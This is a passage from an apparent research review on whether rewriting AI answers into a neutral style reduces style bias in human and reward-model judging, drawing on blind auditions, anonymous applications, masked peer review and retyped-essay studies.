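Here *W* is the share of wrong answers rejected, *R* is the share of correct answers rejected, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher *d*′ means judges are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower *c* means they accept answers more readily. With the average rates in the table, adding a plain justification raises *d*′ only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers *c* from −0.46 to −0.84. The researchers' averages over individual judges also show that judges accepted answers more readily, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong.

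An explanation that makes a judge readier to accept an answer does less harm when the judge is comparing two answers. If both have equally plausible explanations, the effect cancels out. If only one has an explanation, the judge may still favour it after a faithful rewrite.

The effect also varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when explanations were included, while explanations misled open models most. Because the task required checking an image and no people judged the answers, the study doesn't estimate how often a plain explanation would mislead a human rater.

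### Research ideas before and after testing

The study of research ideas from people and AI had experts review proposals that a model had rewritten in a shared style. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, checked those reviews by having researchers carry out some of the ideas. They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about the results. A group of 58 experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, then reviewed the papers and code. These are the average scores out of 10:

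| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas had scored higher on every measure beforehand and scored lower on every measure afterwards, although the final differences were not significant when the researchers treated each idea as one data point. The reviewers of the proposals had therefore overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, even though both were written in the same style.

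Part of the reversal may be due to chance. AI ideas scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than human ones on expected effectiveness across all proposals, but 1.2 points higher among the ideas that researchers carried out. That sample seems to have included AI ideas with unusually high first scores, which would tend to fall towards the average on a second review. This is unlikely to explain the whole change, since AI ideas went from 1.2 points ahead to 0.7 points behind.

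The comments suggest that the first reviewers mainly lacked information. When judging a proposal, many of them assumed that the method would work. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results and noticed problems such as missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs. Changing a proposal's style could not have supplied this information.

The project tests predictions of quality, which is broader than correctness. A research idea isn't simply true or false, and the final scores are still opinions, though better informed. Effectiveness comes closest to a factual test, but it also depends on how well someone carried out the idea. Reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality, so poor execution of the AI ideas probably doesn't explain the difference.

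Without scores for the original proposals, the effect of rewriting is unknown, but the first reviewers' predictions were unreliable even with the source hidden and the style standardized.

### Ties, reading time and the visibility of errors

Rewritten answers look more alike, so raters may declare more ties. Suppose the correct answer leads by *x*, raters choose it with probability σ(*x* − 0.5), choose the wrong one with probability σ(−*x* − 0.5), and otherwise call a tie. With the content and style advantages from the first example, and polish equally common on correct and wrong answers, the results are:

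| Verdict | Original answers | Neutral answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Wrong answer | 31.0% | 26.9% |
| Tie | 19.0% | 23.1% |

Raters' accuracy rises from 61.8% to 65.0% after rewriting if researchers leave out ties, but rewriting seems to have no effect if they count ties as failures. Researchers should therefore decide how to treat ties before collecting votes and report all three figures.

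Rewriting could also change how long raters take. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people took longest to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations, so removing such language might save time. But the researchers started timing only once the whole explanation had appeared, so the result is weak evidence about reading speed. A dense paragraph could take longer to read than a list, which would matter most when raters have a time limit.

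The target length of a rewrite may affect whether raters notice errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), Friedman, Wang and colleagues had 24 people judge whether AI answers to 15 reasoning questions were correct. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words. People recognized wrong answers an estimated 25% of the time when the answers were short, 54% when they were medium and 31% when they were long. For correct answers, the figures were 72%, 81% and 80%.

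These results don't establish an ideal length. Only seven answers were wrong, so each length group had just a few, and some errors may have been easier to spot than others. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 71% for wrong answers of medium length. A better test would present each answer at several lengths.

Friedman and colleagues created the errors by changing only the final conclusion, so that it no longer followed from the reasoning above it, and many participants noticed the mismatch. A rewriter that cut the reasoning to save words would remove the evidence of the error. Cutting a step can also introduce a flaw that people often miss. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants reported an error in only 39.4% of cases with a missing step.

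### A direct test

A direct test would use factual questions whose answers are known to the researchers but not to all the raters. Each pair would contain one correct and one wrong answer, both taken from ordinary AI output so that polish goes with correctness as often as it does in practice. Researchers would randomly assign raters to see either the original or the neutral versions, and measure how often each group chose the correct answer.

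If a rewrite is unfaithful and new attempts don't fix it, the researchers should drop that pair from both groups. Dropping it only from the neutral group would leave the groups judging different questions.

The number of votes needed depends on the expected difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in accuracy from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

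$$n = \frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent votes. In the first example, this gives:

| Pairs tested | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on neutral versions | Votes per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer is more polished | 38% | 62% | About 60 |
| Correct answer is more polished | 82% | 62% | About 80 |
| Equal numbers of both | 60% | 62% | About 6,000 |

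Researchers should report the first two kinds of pair separately, because their effects partly cancel when averaged and are much easier to detect individually. But if the style advantage is only 0.25, detecting the benefit for pairs with a polished wrong answer still takes about 1,000 votes per group.

A practical goal would be to detect an overall rise from 60% to 65%, which requires about 1,470 independent votes per group. The real number is higher because votes from the same person tend to be related. If each rater judges 20 pairs and the correlation between one rater's votes is 0.05, the study needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many votes, or roughly 2,900 per group. That means about 290 raters across both groups, who would spend around 190 hours combined at two minutes per comparison. Adding a third group that sees restyled answers would increase these totals by half.

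A second experiment could vary polish and correctness independently. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, did this for reward models. It began with 1,327 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and GPT-4o produced three versions of each answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting. Matching every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gave nine comparisons per question. If people voted on such comparisons, researchers could estimate the effect of rewriting for any share of correct answers that are polished.

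A human test of style alone would have to replace the short versions. For the general chat questions, these averaged 40 tokens, while the detailed plain-text versions averaged 351 for correct answers and 406 for wrong ones. Summaries that short leave out explanations as well as padding, so a difference in raters' accuracy could come from the missing content. The detailed versions with and without formatting would be a better starting point, because GPT-4o was instructed to remove the formatting without changing the content.

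## What blind auditions, anonymous applications, masked review and retyped essays show

Orchestras, employers, scientific journals and exam boards have tried for decades to keep irrelevant cues out of their decisions. Nobody has directly tested how neutral rewriting affects human raters, so these attempts are the closest evidence available. How far each applies to AI answers depends on what it hides from the judge.

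### Hiding the author or altering the work

A screen at an audition hides the player but doesn't change the music the jury hears. Removing a name from a job application or a scientific paper likewise leaves the rest of the document unchanged. Retyping a handwritten essay changes how the work itself looks, even if the typist keeps every word. Rewriting an AI answer into a neutral style goes further because it replaces the words.

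| Practice | What the judge no longer sees | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Audition screen | The player | The performance |
| Anonymous application | The applicant's name and other personal details | The qualifications and experience |
| Masked peer review | The authors' names and institutions | The paper |
| Retyped essay | The handwriting | The words, including misspelled ones |
| Neutral rewriting | The original wording, tone, length and layout | The content, if the rewriter is faithful |

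The orchestral equivalent of neutral rewriting would be a second musician who listens to each candidate backstage and then plays the piece to the jury in a standard way. The jury could notice a candidate's wrong note only if the second musician copied it, and could not judge the candidate's tone.

AI arenas already hide which model wrote each answer from the visitors comparing them. The evidence from auditions, applications and peer review therefore mostly concerns a precaution that arenas already take, but it also shows how hidden information leaks and what happens when judges lose context. The studies of retyped essays are closer to the extra step of rewriting the answers.

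### Orchestra auditions

Until about 1970, the music directors of leading American orchestras chose most of their players themselves. Most of these orchestras then opened up their auditions, and many put a screen between the candidates and the jury. They adopted the screen in different years and for different rounds, so Goldin and Rouse (2000) could estimate in *Orchestrating Impartiality* whether it helped women. Their audition records came from eight orchestras and covered 7,065 musicians and 588 rounds, from the late 1950s to 1995.

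In the simplest comparison, women's success rate was 2.2 percentage points lower than men's in auditions with a screen in every round, and 0.6 points higher in the other auditions. Goldin and Rouse suspected that screens had attracted more women, including weaker players, but could not confirm this from the data.

They therefore compared the same musicians with and without a screen. In preliminary rounds that led straight to a final, juries advanced 28.6% of these women with a screen and 19.3% without one. The figures for men were 20.2% and 22.5%. Women gained 9.3 points and men lost 2.3, so the screen improved women's chances relative to men's by 11.6 points.

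A regression that also allowed for the year, the size of the round and other factors gave these estimates. The last column is the range of effects that the data can't rule out at the usual 95% level, calculated from the standard errors:

| Round | Effect on women's chances relative to men's | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal | +11.1 points | 6.7 | −2 to +24 |
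| Preliminary, then a semifinal | −2.5 points | 25.1 | −52 to +47 |
| Semifinal | −23.5 points | 13.3 | −50 to +3 |
| Final | +33.1 points | 18.1 | −2 to +69 |

Every interval includes zero. The estimate for finals is especially fragile because it depends on 67 performances by musicians who had reached finals both with and without a screen. In the semifinals, by contrast, the screen appears to have hurt women. Goldin and Rouse suggest that juries may have wanted more women in the final and could favour them only when they could see who was playing.

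The effect on hiring is no clearer. Using a screen in every round raised a woman's estimated chance of getting the job by about 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.3. That would be a large improvement if it were real, since a typical candidate's chance was under 3%.

Goldin and Rouse acknowledged the large standard errors and the contrary result, and based their conclusion on the weight of the evidence. Popular accounts mostly repeated one figure, that a screen makes a woman 50% more likely to pass the preliminary round. The rise from 19.3% to 28.6% is about that size, but it applies only to certain preliminary rounds.

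In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen argued in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* that the study contains no statistically significant evidence that screens help women. The lowest *p*-value in the main regression table is 0.042, and Pallesen points out that it becomes 0.33 after a correction for testing eight results. That *p*-value is for a test of whether the screen changed women's chances, but the central question is whether it changed them more than men's.

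According to Hot Air (2019), Pallesen's post led Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, to read the study, and he agreed with Pallesen. Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra* quotes Gelman's objection to making "a big deal about point estimates" when the standard errors are so large.

The critics are right that the study doesn't establish a benefit, but it doesn't rule one out either, because the interval in the table's first row runs from a slight reduction in women's chances to more than a doubling.

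A French study suggests that looking for one average effect may have been a mistake. In *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024) collected records of 322 competitions at 13 orchestras between 2001 and 2021. They analysed 1,339 performances from later rounds, using only rounds in which every candidate had already passed a screened round, so that an earlier jury's bias could not affect who was left.

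The effect of the screen depended on the instrument. The table shows a woman's odds of advancing relative to a man's, calculated from the coefficients in the study, where 1 means equal odds:

| Share of women among the instrument's players | With a screen | Without a screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Juries favoured whichever sex usually plays the instrument when they could see the players, but tended to choose the less usual sex when a screen hid them. Parodi and colleagues think that a woman who sticks with the trombone, or a man who sticks with the flute, has overcome more discouragement and is often a better player. The evidence that the screen's effect varies with the instrument is fairly strong (the estimate is 2.6 times its standard error), but there is weaker evidence that players of the less usual sex are better.

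The average effect across all instruments could have been near zero, even though seeing the player influenced the juries in both directions. The same could happen with AI answers if a friendly tone won votes on personal questions and lost them on legal ones. Studies of neutral rewriting should therefore report results separately for different kinds of question.

Neither orchestra study had an independent measure of who played best. Parodi and colleagues assume that a jury behind a screen judges quality correctly, which is plausible when the screen leaves the music intact. The assumption is less plausible for neutral rewriting, which can alter an answer's content.

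Orchestras also learned that a screen alone doesn't always hide a candidate's sex, because the sound of a woman's shoes could reveal it. Some orchestras rolled out a carpet. In others, the personnel manager asked a woman to take off her shoes and made the footsteps for her. Goldin and Rouse argue that the music itself revealed little about the player, because candidates played short set excerpts for 5 to 10 minutes. AI answers reveal more about their source even after rewriting, as the source-guessing experiments found, because different models make different points.

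### Anonymous job applications

An experiment in France shows that removing information can hurt the people it is meant to help. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a programme in which the public employment service randomly assigned each firm that chose to take part to receive either anonymous or ordinary résumés. Firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

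One explanation Behaghel and colleagues give is that firms chose whether to take part. Employers who volunteer for such a programme may already treat minority candidates well, and anonymity stops them from doing so, while the most biased firms may have stayed out.

The other explanation is that employers interpret a weakness differently when they know the applicant's background. Suppose a résumé has a two-year gap. An employer who sees that the applicant belongs to a minority may attribute some of the gap to discrimination by other employers. An employer without that information counts the whole gap against the applicant.

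Both explanations could apply to AI answers. Experts who agree to judge rewritten answers may be careful readers whom style hardly influenced anyway, so a trial with them could understate how much rewriting helps when ordinary voters judge. A rewriter can also remove the context that excuses a weakness. If an answer begins "I can't see the rash, but from what you describe...", a rewriter might cut the opening as small talk, and the raters would then see a vague diagnosis without knowing why it is vague.

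An Australian trial also found that anonymity hurt the group it was expected to help. In *Going blind to see more clearly* (Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues, 2017), more than 2,100 public servants from 15 agencies shortlisted applicants for an invented senior post in their own agency. Some, again chosen at random, received applications without identifying details. According to Reason, the team leader told reporters that removing these details made women less likely to be shortlisted. The magazine attributes this to many managers already giving women a slight preference to make up for past discrimination.

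Anonymity worked if the aim was to treat identical applications identically, because it removed a preference, but it made things worse if the aim was to have more women in senior posts. Whether neutral rewriting should remove a preference for clear layout also depends on the aim. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, whose behavioural economics team ran the trial, cautions that the shortlisting was hypothetical. Managers might choose differently when they have to work with the person.

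More favourable results exist, but they come from weaker evidence. HR Career's *'Blind' approach doesn't help diversity* reports that people have credited anonymous recruitment with doubling the proportion of female bosses at the Australian Bureau of Statistics, but it mentions no comparison group, so the share might have risen anyway. A much larger reported effect seems to be fictitious. Pallesen says that an experiment with 5,000 résumés, described in a *New York Times* article, never took place. According to the article, as Pallesen quotes it, the share of women who received interview offers rose from 5% to 54% once identifying details were removed.

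### Masked peer review

In masked review, referees judge a scientific paper without seeing who wrote it. In the best-known experiment in computer science, the organizers of the 2017 Web Search and Data Mining conference (WSDM) randomized whether reviewers could see the authors' identities. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) reports that reviewers who could see them favoured famous authors and those from top-ranked institutions. Later researchers questioned the experiment's design and statistical methods, and proposed a different framework for such tests. Even so, Shah finds that favouritism towards famous authors and prestigious institutions is the most consistent result of studies across several fields.

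But the conclusion can depend on how prestige is measured. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* (Frachtenberg and McConville, 2022) compared 2,439 papers accepted at 56 computer systems conferences, some with masked review and some without. At conferences that showed reviewers the names, each paper's most prominent author had published more papers on average (272 compared with 231), which fits the idea that well-known names get an advantage. At the masked conferences, however, the most prominent author had more citations per paper (45.5 compared with 34.2), which points the other way. Both differences were statistically significant.

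The two researchers had no data on rejected papers, so they could not say which conclusion was right. Researchers who test neutral rewriting face a similar choice about how to measure style. A rewriter might remove the advantage of long answers but not that of confident ones, and researchers who measured only length would call it a success.

Reducing favouritism also doesn't necessarily improve reviews. Shah cites a randomized trial that found no difference in quality between masked and unmasked reviews, as rated by editors and authors. Masking can still change whose papers are accepted. When IOP Publishing's journals made anonymity optional, authors chose it for 22% of papers, and the acceptance rate for less prestigious authors rose by 5.6%.

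Reviewers can sometimes tell who wrote a masked paper. At three conferences that asked reviewers to guess the authors, 70% to 86% of reviews contained no guess. When reviewers did guess, they named at least one author correctly 72% to 85% of the time. They therefore identified an author in 10% to 26% of all reviews, and perhaps more, since some may have known the answer and left the question blank.

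Much of this leakage comes from outside the paper. Over a third of reviewers at two leading conferences admitted to searching online for papers they were reviewing. At another large conference, authors had posted slightly more than half of the submissions publicly, and 21% of those had at least one reviewer who had already seen them. Raters of AI answers could similarly ask a chatbot they know the same question and compare its answer with the two in front of them.

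In a study of seven biomedical journals, masking also failed more often when the reviewer had done more research. Similarly, raters who use several chatbots every day may be the most likely to recognize a familiar one, and they may also be the most likely to volunteer.

Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS) 2023 hid authors' names from reviewers until they had submitted their reviews. Reviewers then saw the names and could change their verdicts. Shah analysed 451 reviews by people who had not yet seen anyone else's opinion of the paper. The overall score changed in 32 of them (7.1%), and the changes had almost no correlation with the rank of the authors' institutions (0.019).

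The authors' names seem to have had little to do with these changes. Reviewers who already knew who the authors were changed 5.5% of their scores, compared with 7.5% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the reviewers knew that the organizers would analyse any changes, which may have made them reluctant to raise a famous author's score.

Raters who judge AI answers twice, first in neutral form and then as written, could also report whether seeing the originals changed their minds. Changes would probably be more common than at ITCS, because an original answer gives raters much more new information than a list of authors' names. Some changes would be corrections by raters who discovered that the rewriter had dropped a caveat.

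### Handwritten and typed essays

In the early 1990s, the Educational Testing Service was preparing to let trainee teachers in the United States take a writing test by hand or on a computer, and wanted to know whether the two groups would receive comparable scores. *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay* (Farnum, Fowles and colleagues, 1992) used essays from students who had each written one by hand and typed another. The researchers had the handwritten essays typed and the typed essays copied out by hand, then had readers score the mixed pile. The study was published in a journal in 1994, with Donald Powers as lead author.

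The handwritten versions received higher average scores than the printed ones, whether the student had originally handwritten or typed the essay. This was unexpected, because earlier research had found that neat handwriting earns higher marks than messy handwriting, which suggested that print might do better still. The result is more convincing because essays were copied both from handwriting into print and from print into handwriting. If the copyists had improved or damaged the essays, the copies would have scored higher or lower than the originals in both cases.

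Michael Russell and Wei Tao repeated the experiment with schoolchildren's essays. For Russell and Tao (2004), in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, typists copied 172 handwritten essays with all their mistakes. Six raters in each of three school grades scored them, and no rater saw the same essay twice. Two raters' scores, added together, gave each essay a total between 4 and 20:

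| Grade | Handwritten | Typed, single-spaced | Typed, double-spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 13.0 |

Essays scored between 1.4 and 2.3 points lower when typed than when handwritten, although the words were the same. Double spacing made the typed essays look longer, which Powers and colleagues had thought might raise their scores, but it made no consistent difference.

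Part of the reason is that print makes mistakes easier to see. Two readers marked every error they noticed in 30 of the essays, each reading half of them in handwriting and half in print. They found an average of 8.2 spelling errors per typed essay and 4.7 per handwritten one. They also marked about four times as many confusing passages in print (1.06 compared with 0.25), but slightly more awkward transitions in handwriting.

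Expectations seem to have contributed too. At first, none of the raters reported applying different standards. After Russell and Tao told them about the earlier results, nearly all the teachers suggested that they may have been harsher on typed essays because they were used to receiving them as final drafts. Four felt closer to students whose handwriting they could see, and one took crossed-out text as a sign of effort.

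A shared format can therefore remove one bias and introduce another. Typing every essay would be fairer than mixing typed and handwritten ones, but it would lower some scores more than others. The readers noticed about 57% as many spelling errors in handwriting as in print. If they would notice 2 errors in one typed essay and 12 in another, they would notice roughly 1 and 7 in handwritten versions. Typing both would widen the gap from 6 errors to 10, which favours the better speller even if the other student has better ideas.

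Making errors easier to see would be an advantage with AI answers, but a neutral format can also raise raters' expectations. They may forgive a missing explanation in an answer that reads like a text message but consider it careless in one that reads like an encyclopedia entry. Telling raters that a rewriter produced the wording might reduce this effect. Russell and Tao's raters had no such warning and believed that students had composed the typed essays on a computer.

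Even retyping an essay can change it. After two rounds of corrections, the researchers checked 3,524 words of their typists' text a third time and found three remaining errors. In two of them, the typist had corrected a student's misspelling despite trying to copy every mistake. These corrections affected fewer than one word in a thousand, but the typists had far less freedom than a language model that has to rephrase each sentence.

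### Changing the text or training the raters

A second experiment compared several ways of closing the gap. For Russell and Tao (2004), in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, eight raters scored 60 other essays from grade 8 in four formats. Four more raters received extra training and scored the same essays in handwriting and ordinary print:

| Raters | Format | Average score |
|---|---|---|
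| Usual training | Handwritten | 15.30 |
| Usual training | Ordinary print | 14.02 |
| Usual training | Print with spelling corrected | 14.83 |
| Usual training | Font resembling handwriting | 15.75 |
| Extra training | Handwritten | 15.07 |
| Extra training | Ordinary print | 15.22 |

Correcting the spelling recovered 0.8 of the 1.3 points lost in print, but the gain was not statistically significant. With the font that looked like handwriting, the scores came out equal, partly because raters had stopped reading closely. Four of the eight raters complained that the font was hard to read, and two others tended to score by general impression because they had trouble reading carefully. If a neutral style were so dense that raters skimmed both answers, researchers could likewise mistake the lack of a style effect for success.

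The extra training also nearly eliminated the gap, reducing it to 0.15 points without changing the essays. The raters learned about the earlier findings, compared the same essays in both formats, and practised scoring four of them each way. The trainers suggested that they keep a mental count of errors and think about what was influencing them before deciding on a score. The trained raters scored print about as generously as raters without the extra training scored handwriting.

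Farnum and colleagues' modified training reduced the gap by only about 25% in a new group of readers. Russell and Tao got a better result, but they trained only four people, so it may not hold for larger groups. The practice with paired examples could also explain the difference. Simply telling the model judges that scored scientific ideas to watch out for style had little effect, and it may have as little effect on people.

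For a panel of experts, this kind of training is a serious alternative to rewriting. The raters could compare a few answers in original and neutral form, discuss why their verdicts differed, and then judge the remaining answers in their original form. This avoids the risk that a rewrite changes how certain an answer sounds or silently corrects its mistakes. Training is much less practical for an arena, where visitors may cast one vote and leave.

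Training raters can make scores for the two formats equal without making them correct. Raters noticed more of the real spelling errors in printed essays than in handwritten ones, so the lower marks they gave printed essays for grammar and spelling may have been more accurate. The training raised those marks to match the ones for handwritten essays, where errors were harder to see. Before training raters to ignore a difference between formats, researchers should check in which format raters find more of the errors.

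## Using judgments of rewritten answers to rank and train models

After a rater compares two rewritten answers, researchers must decide whether to apply the judgment to the rewrites or the originals. Suppose a rater reads the neutral versions of the tap-water answers and chooses A. The researchers can train a reward model to prefer the neutral version of A to the neutral version of B, which matches what the rater saw. Or they can apply the judgment to the originals and train the model to prefer the answer written like a text message to the one with bold type and numbered steps. With this second option, the model learns from the kind of text it will later score.

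### Keeping the verdict with the neutral text

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a content part, *c*, and a style part, *g* × *s*, where *s* is the amount of polish and *g* is how much the model rewards it. Training uses only the difference between the two scores in a pair. If both answers have the same style, that difference is

$$r(A) - r(B) = (c_A - c_B) + g\,(s - s) = c_A - c_B$$

The votes therefore contain no information about *g*. Two reward models could be equally accurate on neutral text even if one rewards bold type and the other penalizes it. The difference would appear only when they scored ordinary answers.

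Real reward models are more complicated than this sum, and the evidence is mixed on how much unfamiliar wording disrupts them. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, in ways that should not change which answer is better. When a language model paraphrased both the questions and the answers, a conventionally trained reward model lost between 5 and 12 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the type of question. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a model paraphrased only the answers, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. Those models had less accuracy to lose, since they were right only 60% to 68% of the time on the original answers. Both tests also gave paraphrases to models trained on ordinary answers, whereas the problem here is how models trained on rewritten answers handle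 ordinary ones.

Changes in format can cause larger drops in accuracy. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the result appears in a box in every correct answer and under a heading in every wrong one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. A reward model trained only on neutral text wouldn't learn to favor boxed results, but it wouldn't learn to ignore the format either.

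Researchers can look for such problems by comparing a reward model's scores for each ordinary answer and its neutral rewrite. *SteerRM* (2026) uses a similar measure, the gap between scores for formatted and plain versions of the same content. If the gaps are large, the reward model isn't ready to score ordinary answers.

Repeatedly retraining the reward model as the language model's writing changes can help it judge unfamiliar text. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this by giving more weight to the training examples that the current language model would be most likely to write. This weighting is unlikely to help if the language model uses headings and none of the neutral examples contain them.

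Developers could instead rewrite every answer before scoring it. Suppose a training run scores eight answers to each of 50,000 questions, and the average rewrite is 400 tokens long. The rewriter would generate 160 million tokens, which would cost $160 at an assumed price of $1 per million. The main obstacles are therefore the delay and the risk of errors, and 400,000 rewrites are too many to check by hand. The model being trained may also learn to rely on the rewriter. If the rewriter silently corrects a wrong answer, that answer earns the same score as a right one, and training no longer discourages the mistake.

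### Carrying the verdict back to the originals

Carrying verdicts back lets the reward model see the full range of styles, paired with votes that those styles did not influence. But style can still predict the votes if polished answers tend to be correct. The next table shows how often the more polished answer wins, using the earlier example in which better content is worth 0.5 and polish is worth 1.0:

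| Pairs in which the correct answer is more polished | Raters see the originals | Raters see neutral versions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 45% |
| 50% | 72% | 50% |
| 70% | 76% | 55% |

Rewriting removes most of the advantage of polish. In the last row, polished answers still win 55% of the time because they are more often correct.

A reward model may exaggerate even a weak association of this kind. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on forum users' votes for up to 15 million pairs of answers. The models' choices correlated more strongly with length than the users' votes did. Early in training, a model agreed with the votes in 82% of pairs where the winning answer was longer, but in only 57% where it was shorter. This reliance on length declined with more data and larger models, but a study with a few thousand expert votes would have far less data to correct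 it.

Researchers can test whether style still predicts the verdicts by training a simple classifier on style alone. *Personalized RewardBench* includes such a test on its own data, with a classifier based on the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The classifier identified the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. The researchers conclude that style doesn't reliably reveal the preferred answer, although the classifier did better than the 50% expected from guessing.

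The main weakness of applying raters' verdicts to the original answers is that a bad rewrite can produce a wrong label. If answer B says "Yes, boiling removes lead" and the rewriter silently corrects it, raters see two correct answers and may choose B. That verdict does little harm if it is used only with the rewritten answers, because it ranks one correct answer above another. If it is applied to the originals, it trains the reward model to prefer B's false claim to the correct answer.

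Changes in certainty can bias the labels in a consistent direction. If the rewriter changes "may help" to "helps" in a careful answer about a supplement, a well-informed rater may reject the rewrite for overstating the evidence. Applying that verdict to the original answer penalizes it for a claim it didn't make. If 5% of rewrites are unfaithful and the failures are independent, almost 10% of pairs contain at least one. Many of these failures won't change the verdict, but researchers who apply verdicts to the original answers have more reason to check the rewrites.

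### Training on both versions

A reward model could also learn from both the original and the rewrite. Wu and colleagues tried this with ordinary paraphrases, training the model to give each answer and its paraphrase similar scores. They then compared its accuracy with that of a conventionally trained model, on RewardBench and on the altered version:

| Type of question | Original text, conventional training | Original text, paraphrase training | Altered text, conventional training | Altered text, paraphrase training |
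|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training made accuracy depend less on wording, but it lowered accuracy on the original text for every type of question. For safety questions, it also lowered accuracy on the altered text.

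A reward model can also learn to ignore style from pairs of answers labeled as ties. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) pair two answers with an unrelated question and train the model to score them equally. Since neither answer is relevant, the model learns not to favor one for its length or layout, and the researchers don't need to list the features it should ignore. They also have a language model improve or damage one quality of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, and label the better version as the winner. The full method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

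Pairing an original answer with its faithful neutral rewrite would give a more direct tie. Both kinds of tie require an assumption that Srivastava and colleagues make explicit: an answer's true quality depends only on attributes such as accuracy and relevance. People who consider presentation part of the answer would reject this assumption.

### What a ranking of rewritten answers measures

Ranking models involves the same choice, but people who publish leaderboards usually make it without saying so. Listing a model's name next to a score from rewritten answers treats the votes as judgments of that model, although the score describes the model and the rewriter together.

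Suppose the content of model A's answers is better than that of model B's by 0.3 in log-odds in the model of a vote. One rewriter suits A's answers and widens the lead to 0.4, while another drops some of A's caveats and puts A behind by 0.2. On the scale where 400 points means odds of ten to one, A leads by 69 points with the first rewriter and trails by 35 with the second. The leaderboard should therefore name the rewriter and its version. If the organizers replace the rewriter, they can't simply combine the new votes with the old ones.

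The score's usefulness depends on what the user will read. If a company rewrites every chatbot answer into its house style before customers see it, and raters judge answers rewritten the same way, the score describes what those customers receive. For someone who uses the chatbot directly, the score is evidence about the content of its answers, provided the rewriter is faithful. It doesn't measure whether the original answers are easy to follow or take too long to read. It can also understate how often the model makes mistakes, because raters don't see the errors that the rewriter has corrected.

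Developers could also tune their models to the rewriter. If the rewriter condenses every answer to 50 words, a model may score well by including every point that might be relevant and relying on the rewriter to pick out the important ones. The model's ordinary users would have to read the long version. Showing raters some of the original answers would help expose this. It would also give readers a second ranking to compare with the first, as style control does without rewriting.

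### Training against added jargon, vagueness and length

Nobody appears to have trained a reward model on human judgments of neutral rewrites. In the closest experiments, researchers either trained a reward model on other kinds of rewritten answers or edited the model after training.

Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used controlled pairs to show that exaggerated style sways reward models more than people, also tried to correct the problem. They took pairs from existing preference data in which neither answer had a particular feature, such as jargon. They then had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer and kept the original verdict. Applying that verdict to the rewritten text is safe only if the added feature doesn't make the losing answer better than the winner.

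They fine-tuned four reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. They then measured how often the models chose the exaggerated version in the controlled pairs, and how often that choice differed from the human majority. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Feature | Chose the exaggerated version | Disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
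| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

On average, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, and training against length, jargon and vagueness together lowered it by only about 0.9%. The clearest improvements were for vagueness and jargon. The result for vagueness is less independent than the others because three of the researchers supplied its human judgments.

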